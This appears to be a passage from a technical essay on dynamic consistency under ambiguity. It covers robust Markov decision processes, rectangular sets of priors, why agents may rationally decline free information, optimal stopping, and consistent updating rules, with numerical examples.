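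The set of two kernels is s-rectangular, since all the uncertainty is about the moves out of s0, but it is not convex. If it were, it would contain a kernel in which both actions lead to the good state with probability 1/2. Nature could choose that kernel and keep it, the agent would have nothing to learn, and the guaranteed value would again be 2.37. This is why the theorem about stationary policies requires convexity. The robust Bellman equation gives 2.37 here because it gives the same value for the two-kernel set as for its convex hull.

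In this example, only one kernel remains after the first move, and the agent does what it had planned. Letting nature choose again at every step would therefore lower the guaranteed value by 1.92 without preventing any reversal of the plan. But the agent has to remember what it has learned. If it solves the problem afresh with both kernels each time it returns to s0, it always tosses the coin, planning to learn from the result, and ends up with 2.37 under either kernel.

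So the robust Bellman equation can fail even when the agent's preferences are consistent. A Bayesian agent that gives each kernel probability 1/2 is dynamically consistent, but it also needs more than one value per state, because its best action in s0 depends on its beliefs. In general, finding the best policy for an even mix of two kernels is NP-hard, as is finding the policy with the best worst case over two kernels. The trader, by contrast, had nothing to remember and lost by re-solving because its preferences changed.

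### What nature knows when it chooses again

Grand-Clément separates three versions of a nature that can change its choice at every step, according to what it sees first.

If nature chooses after seeing the agent's action, only the sa-rectangular hull of the set of kernels matters, and the agent does as well as it would against a fixed kernel from that hull. In the two-kernel example, nature sends every action to the bad state. If nature sees the state but not the action, the same holds for the s-rectangular hull, except that if this hull is not convex, the fixed kernel must come from its convex hull. In both versions, a history-dependent policy has no advantage over a stationary one, and the modeller can use the ordinary algorithms whatever set of kernels the problem started with.

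When nature has to choose the whole transition kernel before seeing the current state, the agent's worst-case value can depend on whether nature may change its choice between steps. Suppose there are two states, and the agent has no choice of action and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. Nature picks the probability that the next state is the first one, which must be the same from both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gets at least about 4.99 if nature's choice is fixed. If nature can change its choice at each step, it can send the agent back and forth between the states, so the agent gets nothing.

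The agent can still reverse its plan when nature is allowed to change its choice. In another example, the agent starts in s0 or s1 with equal probability and the discount factor is 1/2. In s0 the agent picks one of two actions, and the kernel determines which of them pays 1. In s1 the action makes no difference. One kernel ends the process there with no reward, and the other moves the agent to s0, where it can try again. Before it learns its starting state, the agent does best to plan to take the first action in s0 with probability 5/8, which guarantees an expected return of 5/16. The first action pays under the kernel that gives no reward from s1, so favouring it evens out the expected return under the two kernels.

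If the agent then re-solves the problem in s0, the chance of getting there from s1 no longer counts. It picks each action with probability 1/2, which guarantees only 1/4 when evaluated from the planning stage. Nature can choose again at every step here, but the kernel still links the two states within each step, so rectangularity over time doesn't replace rectangularity across states.

*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether to assume a fixed or a changing nature should depend on what the modeller knows about how the real environment differs from the simulator. A fixed nature fits an environment that is a Markov decision process with the simulator's states and actions but different probabilities. A nature that uses the whole history suits an environment with hidden variables, because their effects will look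 to the agent like probabilities that depend on the past. The paper warns that too strong a nature makes the agent prepare for unrealistic cases, while too weak a one leaves out changes the agent may meet.

A modeller may also treat the probabilities as random. In *distributionally robust* Markov decision processes, each step draws a new kernel from a distribution that the agent doesn't know. If the draws are independent across states and the agent doesn't see them, only the average kernel matters, and Grand-Clément shows that the problem reduces to a robust one with an s-rectangular set of average kernels. If the kernel is instead drawn once at the start and then stays fixed, the agent can learn about it, and this simple reduction no longer applies.

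### Sets that are partly rectangular

A fully rectangular set can be far too pessimistic because it allows the worst case in every state at every step. Researchers have proposed several sets that restrict nature's choices while keeping the problem solvable.

"Lightning Does Not Strike Twice" studies a model in which nature can depart from a normal transition kernel at most k times along any trajectory. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.9 normally and 0.5 under a departure, and each success gives a reward of 1. Without discounting, the guaranteed value is 5 if nature can depart at every step, but 8.2 if it can depart at most twice. The agent adds the number of departures so far to its description of the state. The problem can then be solved step by step, and the best policy depends only on the original state and this count.

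This works only if the agent can see when nature has departed from the normal kernel. Grand-Clément questions whether it could, since an agent usually sees only the next state, and a failed step doesn't prove a departure if steps sometimes fail in normal conditions too. An agent that replans must also keep count of the storms that have passed. If it resets to a full budget of k storms after two have passed, it is solving a more dangerous problem than the one it planned for, and may abandon a good plan for that reason alone.

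**k-rectangular sets** extend the same idea to tasks with a fixed number of steps in which the agent visits each state at most once. Nature's choices along a trajectory must fit at least one kernel in the original set, so its earlier choices limit its later ones. The agent sees each choice after acting. k bounds how many different sets of remaining options nature's past choices can leave, so the agent can track which set applies, much as it counts storms.

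In an **r-rectangular set**, every transition is a known mixture of r unknown distributions, called *factors*, and nature chooses the factors independently. For example, a firm might know how its advertising determines the number of customers from each region, but not how customers in any region behave. The same factor can affect many states, so the set is usually not s-rectangular.

If rewards depend only on the current state and action, this does no harm. The worst case for each factor is then the choice that leads to next states with the lowest average value. That choice is the same for every state and action the factor affects, so the agent has no hedge to lose. Grand-Clément proves that the agent's guaranteed value is the same under the narrower set as under its sa-rectangular hull, and concludes that it may be easier to use the hull directly.

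If rewards can depend on the next state, the advantage disappears even with one factor. In an example with two states and two actions, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33 with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that uses one observed transition to guess which state is more likely, and then acts on that guess, guarantees −2.66. Evaluating a fixed policy is also NP-hard when rewards can depend on the next state. Grand-Clément credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding the proof.

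### Which information assumptions permit dynamic programming

*Dynamic programming* means solving a problem step by step with an equation like the robust Bellman equation. Most existing algorithms for robust reinforcement learning rely on it, so Wang and colleagues worked out when it gives the right answer. They let the agent and nature each use a strategy that depends on the whole history, on the current state and the time, or on the current state alone. They combined the nine possible pairings with four assumptions about nature's set and about whether the agent may randomise, and found that dynamic programming gives the right answer in 31 of the 36 cases.

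| Nature's set | Agent's actions | Where dynamic programming fails |
|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | Random or not | Nowhere |
| s-rectangular and convex | Random | Nowhere |
| s-rectangular, not convex | Random | Nature's strategy uses only the state, and the agent's also uses the time or the history |
| s-rectangular, convex or not | Never random | The same cases, and also where nature's strategy uses state and time and the agent's uses the history |

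In all five cases where dynamic programming fails, the agent's strategy can use more information than nature's. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the agent's ability to learn about nature through a series of well-chosen actions. In the two-kernel example, which is one of the five, the agent uses the history and nature doesn't. Dynamic programming always works when nature can use at least as much information as the agent.

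The last row has an extra failure because an agent that may not randomise can also gain by using the history as a source of randomness. If earlier transitions were random, the agent can base its actions on them, and a nature without access to the history cannot anticipate those actions. Convexity of nature's set does not help in that row, since the restriction is on the agent's choices.

Wang and colleagues also propose a learning policy for the case where nature is fixed and the agent can use the history. The policy explores enough to estimate nature's kernel, then acts on the estimate. They prove that it approaches the best guaranteed value as the discount factor approaches 1. So even when dynamic programming fails, an agent with time to learn over a long trajectory can recover most of the value it would lose by following the robust Bellman equation.

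Their framework addresses whether a state-by-state calculation finds the best policy, which is a different question from Epstein and Schneider's. It assumes s-rectangularity or sa-rectangularity, so none of its 36 cases covers an uncertainty set that links different states, as the trader's shared weather does.

### Tasks without an end

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.005 of its value. Discounting therefore suits long tasks poorly, and some researchers instead use the average reward per step over unlimited time. Under this criterion, the two-kernel agent gets 1/2 if nature is fixed, 1/4 if nature can choose again before each action, and 0 if nature can choose after each action. One wasted move at the start no longer lowers the agent's average reward, but assuming that nature can change still does.

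Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, study this criterion for sa-rectangular sets, where nature chooses after seeing the agent's action. The best average can depend on the starting state, because some states may lead to regions the agent can never leave. Building on earlier work, they show that a single stationary, deterministic policy is still optimal from every starting state, even if nature uses the whole history. For finite tasks, they also show that for any tolerance there is a number of steps, the same for all starting states, after which the policy's expected average falls short of the optimum by at most that tolerance, whatever nature does. An agent that recalculates partway through such a task, using the same sa-rectangular set, has no reason to switch from this policy.

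The average can also be extremely sensitive to which kernels the set contains. Wang and Atia describe a state that gives no reward and leads, with probability ε at each step, to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The long-run average is 1 for every positive ε and 0 if ε is zero. The worst-case average is therefore 1 if the set only allows ε of 0.001 or more, and 0 if it also allows ε to be zero. The difference is much smaller for an agent that stops after 300 steps, because its expected average is only about 0.14 when ε is 0.001, compared with 0 when ε is zero.

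## Will an agent that foresees its own reversal refuse information?

The agents in the examples so far made plans without expecting to abandon them. Economists call such agents *naive*. A *sophisticated* agent knows in advance what it will prefer after each observation and plans accordingly. Both kinds of agent lose by their reversals, since a naive agent may pay for a choice it will not use and a sophisticated one may refuse free information.

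### The naive agent

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that a naive agent can end up with a *strictly dominated* outcome, one worse than an available alternative whatever happens. In the urn example, suppose an agent facing problem 2 can either bet on black at once or pay 0.05 to wait for the announcement and then choose a colour. Betting on black at once guarantees 7/12, or about 0.58. Waiting and then betting on red guarantees 2/3 − 0.05, or about 0.62, so a naive agent pays to wait.

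If the announcer then says "not yellow", an agent that uses full Bayesian updating prefers black and bets on it. It could have made this bet without paying the fee, so it is 0.05 poorer whichever ball is drawn. It would have paid any fee below 1/12. In the login incident, the same agent would plan to patch the bug but delay the repair until the provider check had finished. It would then restore the configuration file instead, which it could have done at the start.

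Al-Najjar and Weinstein think no rational agent would accept this once someone had explained it. Siniscalchi rejects most of their other criticisms but agrees with this one. He treats naivety as a form of bounded rationality, since a rational agent's preferences should at least never lead it to a dominated choice.

### Consistent planning

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz advised a person whose tastes change predictably to choose "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". Siniscalchi extended this approach, called *consistent planning*, to ambiguity. The agent starts with the last decisions and works out what it will prefer at each, given its updated beliefs. It rules out every plan that requires a different choice, moves back one step, and chooses the best of the plans that remain. If it will be indifferent between options at a later point, it assumes it will choose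 the one it prefers now.

Siniscalchi's example uses an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportion. The agent has two options:

- A safe option pays 1/2 on amber or blue and 1 on green.
- A flexible option pays 1 on green. If the ball is not green, the agent learns this and then bets 1 on amber or on blue.

The best plan is to take the flexible option and bet on blue, which guarantees 2/3. But after learning that the ball is not green, the agent will prefer amber, and the flexible option followed by a bet on amber guarantees only 1/3. A sophisticated agent therefore takes the safe option, which guarantees 1/2. It would prefer to have the later bet on amber removed in advance, although it knows it will regret the removal once it learns that the ball is not green.

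Strotz described such a person as a series of selves with conflicting aims. Siniscalchi shows that a single ranking of decision trees, made at the outset, is enough to describe the agent. The sophisticated agent is indifferent between a tree that offers both later bets and one that offers only amber, and it prefers a tree that offers only blue to either. An observer can therefore identify sophistication from the agent's advance choices, without asking what it believes it will do later.

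Suppose the rule for ties instead required that an agent that will be indifferent between two actions later also be indifferent between them now. Siniscalchi proves that, for nearly all the models in use, this requirement restores the sure-thing principle and so rules out Ellsberg's choices.

### The price of not being told

Suppose the urn agent can choose, at no cost, whether to hear the announcement before it bets. If it declines, it bets without knowing whether the ball is yellow.

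| Updating rule | Problem | Bet if not told | Bet it foresees if told | Loss of guaranteed value from being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 1 | black, 1/3 | black, 1/3 | 0 |
| Full Bayesian | 2 | red, 2/3 | black, 7/12 | 1/12 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | black, 1/3 | red, 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2 | red, 2/3 | red, 2/3 | 0 |

A fee lowers the payoff on every colour by the same amount, so a sophisticated agent would pay up to 1/12 to avoid the information. Its updating rule determines which problem it would pay in. In the login incident with a backup provider, the full Bayesian agent would skip a free check of the provider's status, because it knows that a good result would make it restore the file.

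Dilation gives a starker case, because the agent in the two-coin example gives up a bet worth 1/2 for a sure 0.40 whichever answer it hears. Under either updating rule, a sophisticated agent would therefore pay up to 0.10 not to hear the answer. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* argues that an agent whose uncertainty is a set of probability distributions is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, because doing so avoids dilation.

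### Good's theorem

This conflicts with a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent with a single prior. For possible observations o and actions a,

Σ P(o) · max over a of E[u(a) | o] ≥ max over a of Σ P(o) · E[u(a) | o].

The left side is the value of choosing after the observation, and the right side is the value of choosing before it. The left side can't be smaller, because the action that is best without the observation is still available after it. It is larger whenever some possible observation would change the best action. For instance, the warning light on the pump cuts the technician's average cost from 20 to 9.80.

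The proof of Good's theorem requires the agent to choose after each observation by the same standard it used in advance. A maxmin agent instead judges each branch it reaches by the worst prior for that branch. The action it originally preferred is still available, but the agent will not take it. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, confirm that Good's theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules, and they stress that the result depends on how the agent handles a sequence of decisions.

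Good's theorem can also fail without ambiguity. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good assumed an agent certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An expected-utility agent that isn't certain of this can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information. Like the ambiguity-averse agent, it refuses because of what it expects to do with the information.

### The charge of irrationality

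Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proved a converse to Good's theorem for lotteries with known probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers lottery B to lottery A. Now suppose it must choose between them before a die roll that gives it a 1/6 chance of playing the chosen lottery and otherwise gives it a fixed third lottery. If the agent now prefers A, it violates the independence axiom.

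Wakker then lets the agent learn the result of the roll before it chooses. If it accepts this information, it will choose B whenever its choice matters, so accepting amounts to choosing B in advance. If it declines, it can choose A in advance. It prefers A, so it declines. Any violation of independence can be put in this form, so an agent that never declines free information must satisfy independence and, with a few standard conditions, maximise expected utility. Wakker notes that the argument also works for unknown probabilities if the sure-thing principle replaces independence. The urn is an example, with "not yellow" corresponding to the die roll.

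One objection is that the argument assumes dynamic consistency, which would make it empty. Wakker answers that the agent only has to foresee its later choice, not approve of it. However, he assumes that the agent will choose B once the die has come up, without regard to the lottery it might have received instead. The argument does not apply to an agent whose later choices take account of that lottery, as Machina proposed.

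Wakker also assumes that the information changes nothing else. People may decline information because they fear bad news or want to avoid responsibility, and he would include such motives in the description of the outcomes. He admits that this can make the defence look circular, and suggests that readers may take the paper partly as a proposal about how decision theory should define its terms.

The statisticians Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld raised the problem again in 2008. Seidenfeld responds to dilation by rejecting the worst-case rule. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to ambiguity aversion itself. They argue that a statistician who chose not to look at free data should be embarrassed, and that an agent that lacks reliable information should value it more than others do.

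They also consider the defence that people often have good reason to restrict their own future choices. A player in a game may do so to influence an opponent, and a smoker may flush away cigarettes to avoid giving in to a craving. But an agent's set of priors is a model it built to help it think, so an agent that dislikes the choices the model will lead to can change the model.

### Siniscalchi's reply

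Siniscalchi answers that the agent in these examples is choosing between information and commitment. By declining the announcement, it gives up information but commits itself to a choice based on its present preferences. He compares this with someone who prefers an even chance of 10 to a sure 2. That preference does not show that the person likes risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff.

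Letting the agent commit to a bet both with and without the information would isolate its attitude to information. The urn agent that must bet on red after "not yellow" is indifferent to hearing the announcement. More generally, an agent that can commit to any plan can commit to one that ignores the news, so information can't hurt it.

The announcement in the urn example is useless even to an agent that can commit, because the agent has no decision to make after "yellow". Siniscalchi therefore changes the example so that information is useful. With the urn's numbers, suppose an agent that declines the announcement must choose between a bet on "black or yellow" and a bet on red alone. An agent that hears the announcement collects 1 if the color is yellow and otherwise picks black or red. With commitment, the announcement raises the guaranteed value from 7/12 to 2/3, because the agent can now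 bet on "red or yellow". A full Bayesian agent that can't commit will pick black if the color isn't yellow, so its guaranteed value stays at 7/12.

In another of his examples, information keeps a little of its value. The agent wins 1 for correctly guessing a hidden state, α or β. Before guessing, it can see a signal that is also α or β. Under every prior, the signal is right with probability 0.90, and each of the two possible errors has probability 0.05. The agent doesn't know how the 0.90 divides between the two states, and the two extreme priors assign all of it to α or all of it to β.

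| Situation | What the agent does | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Guesses either state | 0.05 |
| Signal, with commitment | Follows the signal | 0.90 |
| Signal, without commitment, full Bayesian updating | Guesses the opposite of the signal | 0.10 |

Suppose the signal is α. Under the prior that gives all 0.90 to β, an α signal must be an error, so the worst case for following it is 0. The worst case for guessing β is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, so the agent guesses β. The signal is worth 0.85 to an agent that can commit and 0.05 to one that can't. A maximum-likelihood agent would follow the signal, because it keeps only the prior under which that signal was most likely.

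Siniscalchi has shown that the agent does not dislike information as such. He answers the question of whether the agent should change its model by saying that theorists should study only preferences that have survived reflection, and that an agent displeased with a model would already have discarded it. This is a fair answer about people whose preferences are given, but it is less convincing for someone who is designing an agent and can still choose its rule. If a rule makes the agent bet against a signal that is right nine times in ten, the designer has a strong reason to choose another.

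### Hill's result

Hill disputes the calculation behind the charge because it values both options using the same set of priors. An agent that agrees to hear a report learns something about what it will later believe, and if it is consistent in Hill's sense, its present beliefs must fit those later beliefs. He compares this to buying insurance, where the buyer should judge each policy by the probability of damage under that policy.

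Let C be the agent's set of priors if it declines the information and C_I its set if it accepts. Hill proves that a consistent agent never loses by accepting, whatever options it will later have, if and only if C_I lies inside C.

In his example, the investor in the drug company expects to learn whether the drug's performance is regular, an outcome with a 1/3 chance. Someone then offers to tell her whether the performance is bad.

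- If the offer adds to what she expected, she will learn the performance exactly. She still gives "regular" a chance of 1/3, and now puts the chance of "bad" between 2/9 and 4/9. Her new set lies inside the old one, so she always accepts.
- If the offer replaces what she expected, she will learn only whether performance is bad, which she gives a chance between 1/5 and 3/5. After "not bad", the chance of "regular" could be anything from 1/3 to 1. A bet of 1 on "regular" was worth 1/3 and is now worth (2/5)(1/3), or 2/15. If this is the bet she holds, she declines.

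Hill concludes that an agent refuses information only when accepting it would mean losing other information that it expected to receive. The refusal is then an ordinary choice between sources of information, like declining to swap one newspaper for another.

The explanation fits the investor better than the urn. An agent that agrees to hear "yellow" or "not yellow", and expects no other news, needs a rectangular set of priors. The only rectangular sets inside the urn's original set are single priors, such as exactly 40 red balls. So when the agent agrees to listen, it must either drop its ambiguity or adopt priors it did not hold before. If it adopts the rectangular hull, problem 2 is worth 7/12 to it with the announcement and 2/3 without, so it refuses the announcement to avoid losing the same 1/12 as before. But refusing brings it no other news, so the announcement replaces nothing unless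 the agent had been expecting a different report, such as whether the ball is black.

### When to stop looking

An agent must often decide how much more information to gather before doing something irreversible. Abraham Wald gave this problem its classic form in the 1940s. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) solves it for a maxmin agent that uses full Bayesian updating.

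Consider a company with a new drug that either works or doesn't. The company can launch the drug or abandon it, and neither decision can be undone. Before deciding, it can run trials at a constant cost. If the drug works, proof arrives at some random time. If it doesn't, proof never arrives, so the longer the trials run without proof, the less likely it is that the drug works.

Suppose the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, trials cost 0.1 a month, and, if the drug works, proof arrives at a rate of one per month. A Bayesian company abandons the drug when its probability of working falls to 0.1. At that point, the cost of another short period of trials equals the expected benefit of avoiding a mistake.

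Now suppose the company thinks the probability that the drug works is between 0.50 and 0.95. At the start, the worst case for a plan to run trials is a prior of 0.50, because the company would then probably pay for them in vain. Its best plan is therefore the best one for that prior, which is to abandon the drug after 2.2 months without proof.

When that time comes, the low prior has fallen to 0.10, but the high one is still 0.68. The company is about to abandon the drug, but the worst case for abandoning it is that it works, so the company continues. A naive company goes on like this until the high prior has also fallen to 0.10, after 5.1 months. This is the *prolonged learning* of the title, which Auster and colleagues compare to a theorist who can't give up on a theorem after many failed attempts to prove it.

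A sophisticated company foresees this. Early on, while it still worries most about futile trials, it wants to prevent its later self from running them for months, which it can do only by abandoning the drug now. But if it were certain to abandon the drug now, its worst case would be that the drug works, and it would rather continue. Auster and colleagues show that the company resolves the conflict by randomising. Over a period around the point where the worst case switches, it abandons the drug at a random moment, at a rate that makes its expected payoff the same whether or not the drug works. If it has not abandoned the drug by the end of this period, it continues for as long as the naive company does.

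With the numbers above, their equations give the following results. The last column shows the expected payoff under the worst of the company's original priors.

| Company | When it abandons the drug if no proof arrives | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out its first plan | After 2.2 months | 0.790 |
| Sophisticated | 42 per cent chance of a random time between 0.9 and 3.0 months, otherwise after 5.1 months | 0.725 |
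| Naive | After 5.1 months | 0.690 |

The sophisticated company can therefore stop too soon as well as too late. No Bayesian company with a single prior from the same set would abandon the drug before 2.2 months, but the sophisticated one might abandon it after one month, when its probabilities that the drug works range from 0.27 to 0.87.

Which error is more likely depends on the size of the set of priors. With little ambiguity, the random period disappears and the sophisticated company's only error is searching too long. As ambiguity grows, the earliest possible stopping time gets earlier and the latest gets later. If the company considers every probability from 0 to 1, failure to find proof never narrows the set, and the company abandons the drug at a constant rate. In this example, it stops after 3.2 months on average if the drug doesn't work. When the drug is very unlikely to work, a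 Bayesian company with an accurate prior spends less time on trials, but the company with the widest set spends more because proof is less likely to cut the trials short.

Randomising helps only if the company thinks of nature as choosing the worst prior without seeing the outcome of the randomisation. Auster and colleagues find that if nature can see the outcome and ambiguity is large, the company still stops early, but at one particular point instead of over a period. They find the same two errors when evidence arrives gradually instead of in a single breakthrough.

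### Stopping with rectangular priors

Most earlier work on stopping under ambiguity, including Frank Riedel's 2009 paper, assumes that the set of priors is rectangular. Auster and colleagues explain that one prior in the set is then the worst at every date. The agent behaves like a Bayesian with that prior, and ordinary dynamic programming gives two fixed stopping boundaries, one for each action. The agent never reverses its plan, so it has no reason to stop early to prevent a later reversal.

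If the drug company replaces its set of priors with the rectangular hull, it still doesn't stop at the right time. At every date it can fear both that proof is unlikely to arrive and that abandoning the drug would be a mistake. It then plans to run trials for 5.0 months and does so. Under its original priors, this guarantees 0.696, barely more than the naive company's 0.690 and less than the sophisticated company's 0.725. As in the urn example, the hull eliminates the reversal but recovers little of the loss.

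A rectangular agent can also turn down information, but for the more ordinary reason that it costs too much. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), Larry Epstein and Shaolin Ji study an agent that can bet on red or blue from an ambiguous urn, or take a bet with known odds, and can first pay for noisy signals about the ambiguous urn. More ambiguity makes the agent sample for longer, up to a cut-off. Beyond the cut-off it buys no signals, because learning enough to make the ambiguous bet attractive would cost too much. An agent that starts sampling never ends up taking the bet with known odds, because if that bet were the best choice later, it would have been the best choice at the start.

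## Can an agent keep to its plan and still learn?

A sophisticated agent takes its later preferences as given and plans around them. Some theorists instead want the agent to carry out its original plan, so they change either its later preferences or how much those preferences affect its choices. An agent that follows its plan still responds to observations, because the plan specifies a response to each one. Theorists disagree about what the agent should believe after an observation and how much it has to remember.

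### Resolute choice

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed *resolute choice*, in which an agent picks the best plan and then carries it out, even if a later calculation would favour a different action. In problem 2 of the urn example, a resolute agent with full Bayesian beliefs prefers black after learning "not yellow" but still bets on red. It loses 1/63 by its later standard but avoids a loss of 1/12 by its earlier one.

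Hanany and Klibanoff point out that McClennen does not specify how the agent brings its choice into line with the plan. Machina's rule removes the tension by changing the preference itself, so the agent still ranks its options as it did at the start and wants to bet on red. Under both proposals, the possibility of a yellow ball still affects the bet even though yellow was not drawn. Jean-Yves Jaffray suggested a compromise in 1999, in which the agent looks for a plan that is "not too bad" under both its earlier and its later preferences.

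### Choosing which priors to update

Hanany and Klibanoff wanted an agent that follows its plan without acting against its preferences and still judges by the worst case over updated priors. They let the plan and the available options decide which priors the agent updates. Their main rule has four steps:

1. Before the observation, the agent picks the best plan, using its whole set of priors.
2. After observing E, it finds the priors under which this plan does at least as well as every available plan with the same payoffs outside E.
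3. It works out the plan's expected utility given E under each of these supporting priors and notes the lowest figure.
4. It keeps every prior in the original set under which the plan does at least that well given E, applies Bayes' rule to those priors, and chooses by the worst case.

In problem 1 the plan is to bet on black. The priors that support this plan have at least as many black balls as red, which means 40 red balls or fewer, and the lowest chance of black among them is 1/2. In problem 2 the plan is to bet on red, and the supporting priors have 40 red balls or more.

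| After "not yellow" | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red balls still considered possible | 30 to 40 | 40 to 50 |
| Chance of black | 1/2 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 1/2 |
| Worst case for a bet on black | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| Worst case for a bet on red | 3/7 | 1/2 |

The agent now prefers its planned bet in both problems. In problem 2, discarding only the priors with fewer than 32 red balls would be enough to make red look at least as good as black. Hanany and Klibanoff use a cut-off of 40 because they assume that the agent can also randomise. After "not yellow", tossing a coin to choose between the two colours wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn holds, so the agent will keep to red only if that bet is worth at least 1/2.

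The method works in general because the plan's worst remaining prior is one of the supporting priors, under which no alternative does better than the plan. An alternative's worst case is at most its value under that prior, so it can't beat the plan's worst case. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a supporting prior always exists and that the four steps keep as many priors as consistency allows.

### Why the options matter

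When the agent can also choose a sure 19/36 after "not yellow", an option Hanany and Klibanoff call "Hedge", it can't use one set of beliefs for both problems. To keep to its plan in problem 1, it must put the chance of black between 19/36 and 4/7, or roughly 30 to 36 red balls. In problem 2 it must put the chance between 4/9 and 17/36, or roughly 45 to 50 red balls, and the two ranges don't overlap.

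The options available to the agent matter even when its plan is the same. Suppose yellow always pays 1, and the agent's best plan pays 2 on black and 1 on red. That plan is worth 4/3 under every prior in the urn's set.

- If the only alternative pays 1.6 on black and 1.5 on red, the agent will keep to the plan only if its worst-case chance of black is at least 5/9.
- If the only alternative pays 3.1 on black and nothing on red, that chance must be at most 10/21, or about 0.48.

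In advance, both alternatives are worse than the plan, at about 1.33 and 1.28. No single set of updated priors works against both, so the rule has to depend on what the agent turned down. Hanany and Klibanoff prove this in general. They also show that the agent can ignore any option that is worse than another available one on the branch that occurred.

Their guarantee still allows a strict preference to turn into a tie. Suppose the agent can divide its stake between an option that pays 1 on black and 2 on red and one that pays 3 on black and nothing on red. Both pay 1 on yellow. An even split is strictly best in advance. After learning "not yellow", the agent will keep to that split only if its worst-case chance of black is exactly 1/2, and even then it is indifferent between the split and several alternatives. No rule that updates beliefs for all maxmin agents can avoid this.

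Despite these limits, the rules work for any observation that every prior gives positive probability, while a rectangular set protects the agent only along one information structure. If the set is rectangular for the observation, the four steps discard nothing and give the same result as full Bayesian updating. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) developed algorithms for this type of update in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* and describe the algorithms as easy to implement.

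### The sunk-cost objection

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's sunk-cost example applies to this rule. With the prize scaled to 1, paying the fee before the announcement raises the payoff on yellow from 0 to 1, which turns problem 1 into problem 2.

| Fee | Pay, then bet on red | Don't pay, then bet on black | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | pay, bet on red |
| 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 | don't pay, bet on black |

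An agent that paid 0.30 and one that declined to pay 0.35 know the same facts about the ball once they learn it is not yellow. A correct bet gains each of them the same amount, and the first agent cannot recover its fee. Yet one bets on red and the other on black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that this should embarrass a rational agent.

Siniscalchi replies that the argument does not depend on the fee. An agent who received the yellow payoff free and one who never had it would still bet differently. The fee only determines which plan was best, so the objection depends on whether an agent may take forgone payoffs into account.

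The comparison with ordinary sunk costs is also imperfect. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive gains nothing by it from any point of view. But if the urn agent pays 0.30 and then ignores the fee by betting on black, its guaranteed value at the start is 0.28, less than the 0.33 it could have had without paying. The fee is worth paying only if the agent keeps to the red bet.

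Al-Najjar and Weinstein's other objection is harder to answer. They hold that beliefs should change only in response to facts, and they cite the game theorist Robert Aumann's remark that people sensibly ask experts for probabilities but not for tastes. Under the four-step rule, two agents that hear the same announcement can reach different conclusions. The agent that paid the fee concludes that the urn holds at least 40 red balls, and the agent that didn't concludes that it holds at most 40. In the login incident, the agent would estimate that bugs caused at least 40 of the 120 incidents if there was a backup provider, and at most 40 if there wasn't. An engineer who asked it how common bugs were would get an answer that depended on the backup provider, which is irrelevant to the question.

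Siniscalchi defends the logic of the rule but shares this worry, and his example strengthens it. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black. In the version he gives to avoid a tie, the maximum number of red balls is slightly more than 30, say 31.

- If yellow pays 1, the best plan is to bet on red. After "not yellow" the agent keeps only the priors with 30 or 31 red balls, so it is almost certain of the odds.
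- If yellow pays nothing, the best plan is to bet on black. The agent keeps every prior with 30 red balls or fewer, so the chance of black could be anything from 1/2 to 1.

After receiving the same information, one agent faces almost no ambiguity and the other faces a great deal. Siniscalchi finds this hard to reconcile with the usual view, dating back to Ellsberg, that ambiguity depends on the quality of one's information. He adds that the problem is specific to ambiguity, because an agent that acts on a single probability distribution can let forgone payoffs affect its choices without changing its view of which events are likely.

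Hanany and Klibanoff suggest that dynamic consistency can be seen as a "rationalization property", meaning that the later preferences support the earlier choice. On this reading, the updated set of priors is a tool for choosing and should not be used as a summary of the evidence. This supports using the update rule for the decision the agent planned, but it gives no reason to trust the same set for an unplanned decision, since the agent discarded priors to suit a plan that has no bearing on the new question.

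Al-Najjar and Weinstein also call the rule circular, because it uses the best action to determine the beliefs that are meant to determine the best action. They say an agent that already has a plan gains nothing from the rule beyond the advice to stick to it. This objection is fair for foreseen choices, but it would apply equally to any method that guarantees the agent keeps to its plan.

### Updating relative to the original policy

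The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent had a different motive. They wanted decisions, such as a central bank's interest-rate policy, that hold up if the model behind them is somewhat wrong. Epstein and Schneider restate their method in terms of sets of priors. The agent has a reference model P and allows any model Q within a distance r₀ of it:

V₀(h) = min over Q with d(Q, P) ≤ r₀ of E_Q[Σ β^t · u(h_t)].

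Here h is a policy, β is the discount factor, and d is a discounted form of relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence). One can think of r₀ as a limit on the total amount by which an imaginary opponent can distort the reference model.

To update, the agent goes back to the policy h* that it chose at the start and the model Q* that was worst for it. After observation o, the remaining budget is the amount of distortion that Q* contained on that branch:

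r_o = d(Q*(· | o), P(· | o)).

The agent then considers only the conditional models that come from its original set and lie within r_o of the reference model.

This keeps the original policy optimal without requiring a rectangular set. If some other model within the remaining budget were worse for h* after o, the opponent could have chosen it from the start without using more budget, and Q* would not have been the worst case. So Q* is still the worst case on the branch. Provided that the agent could mix its options, the policy was also the best response to Q*, and it still is.

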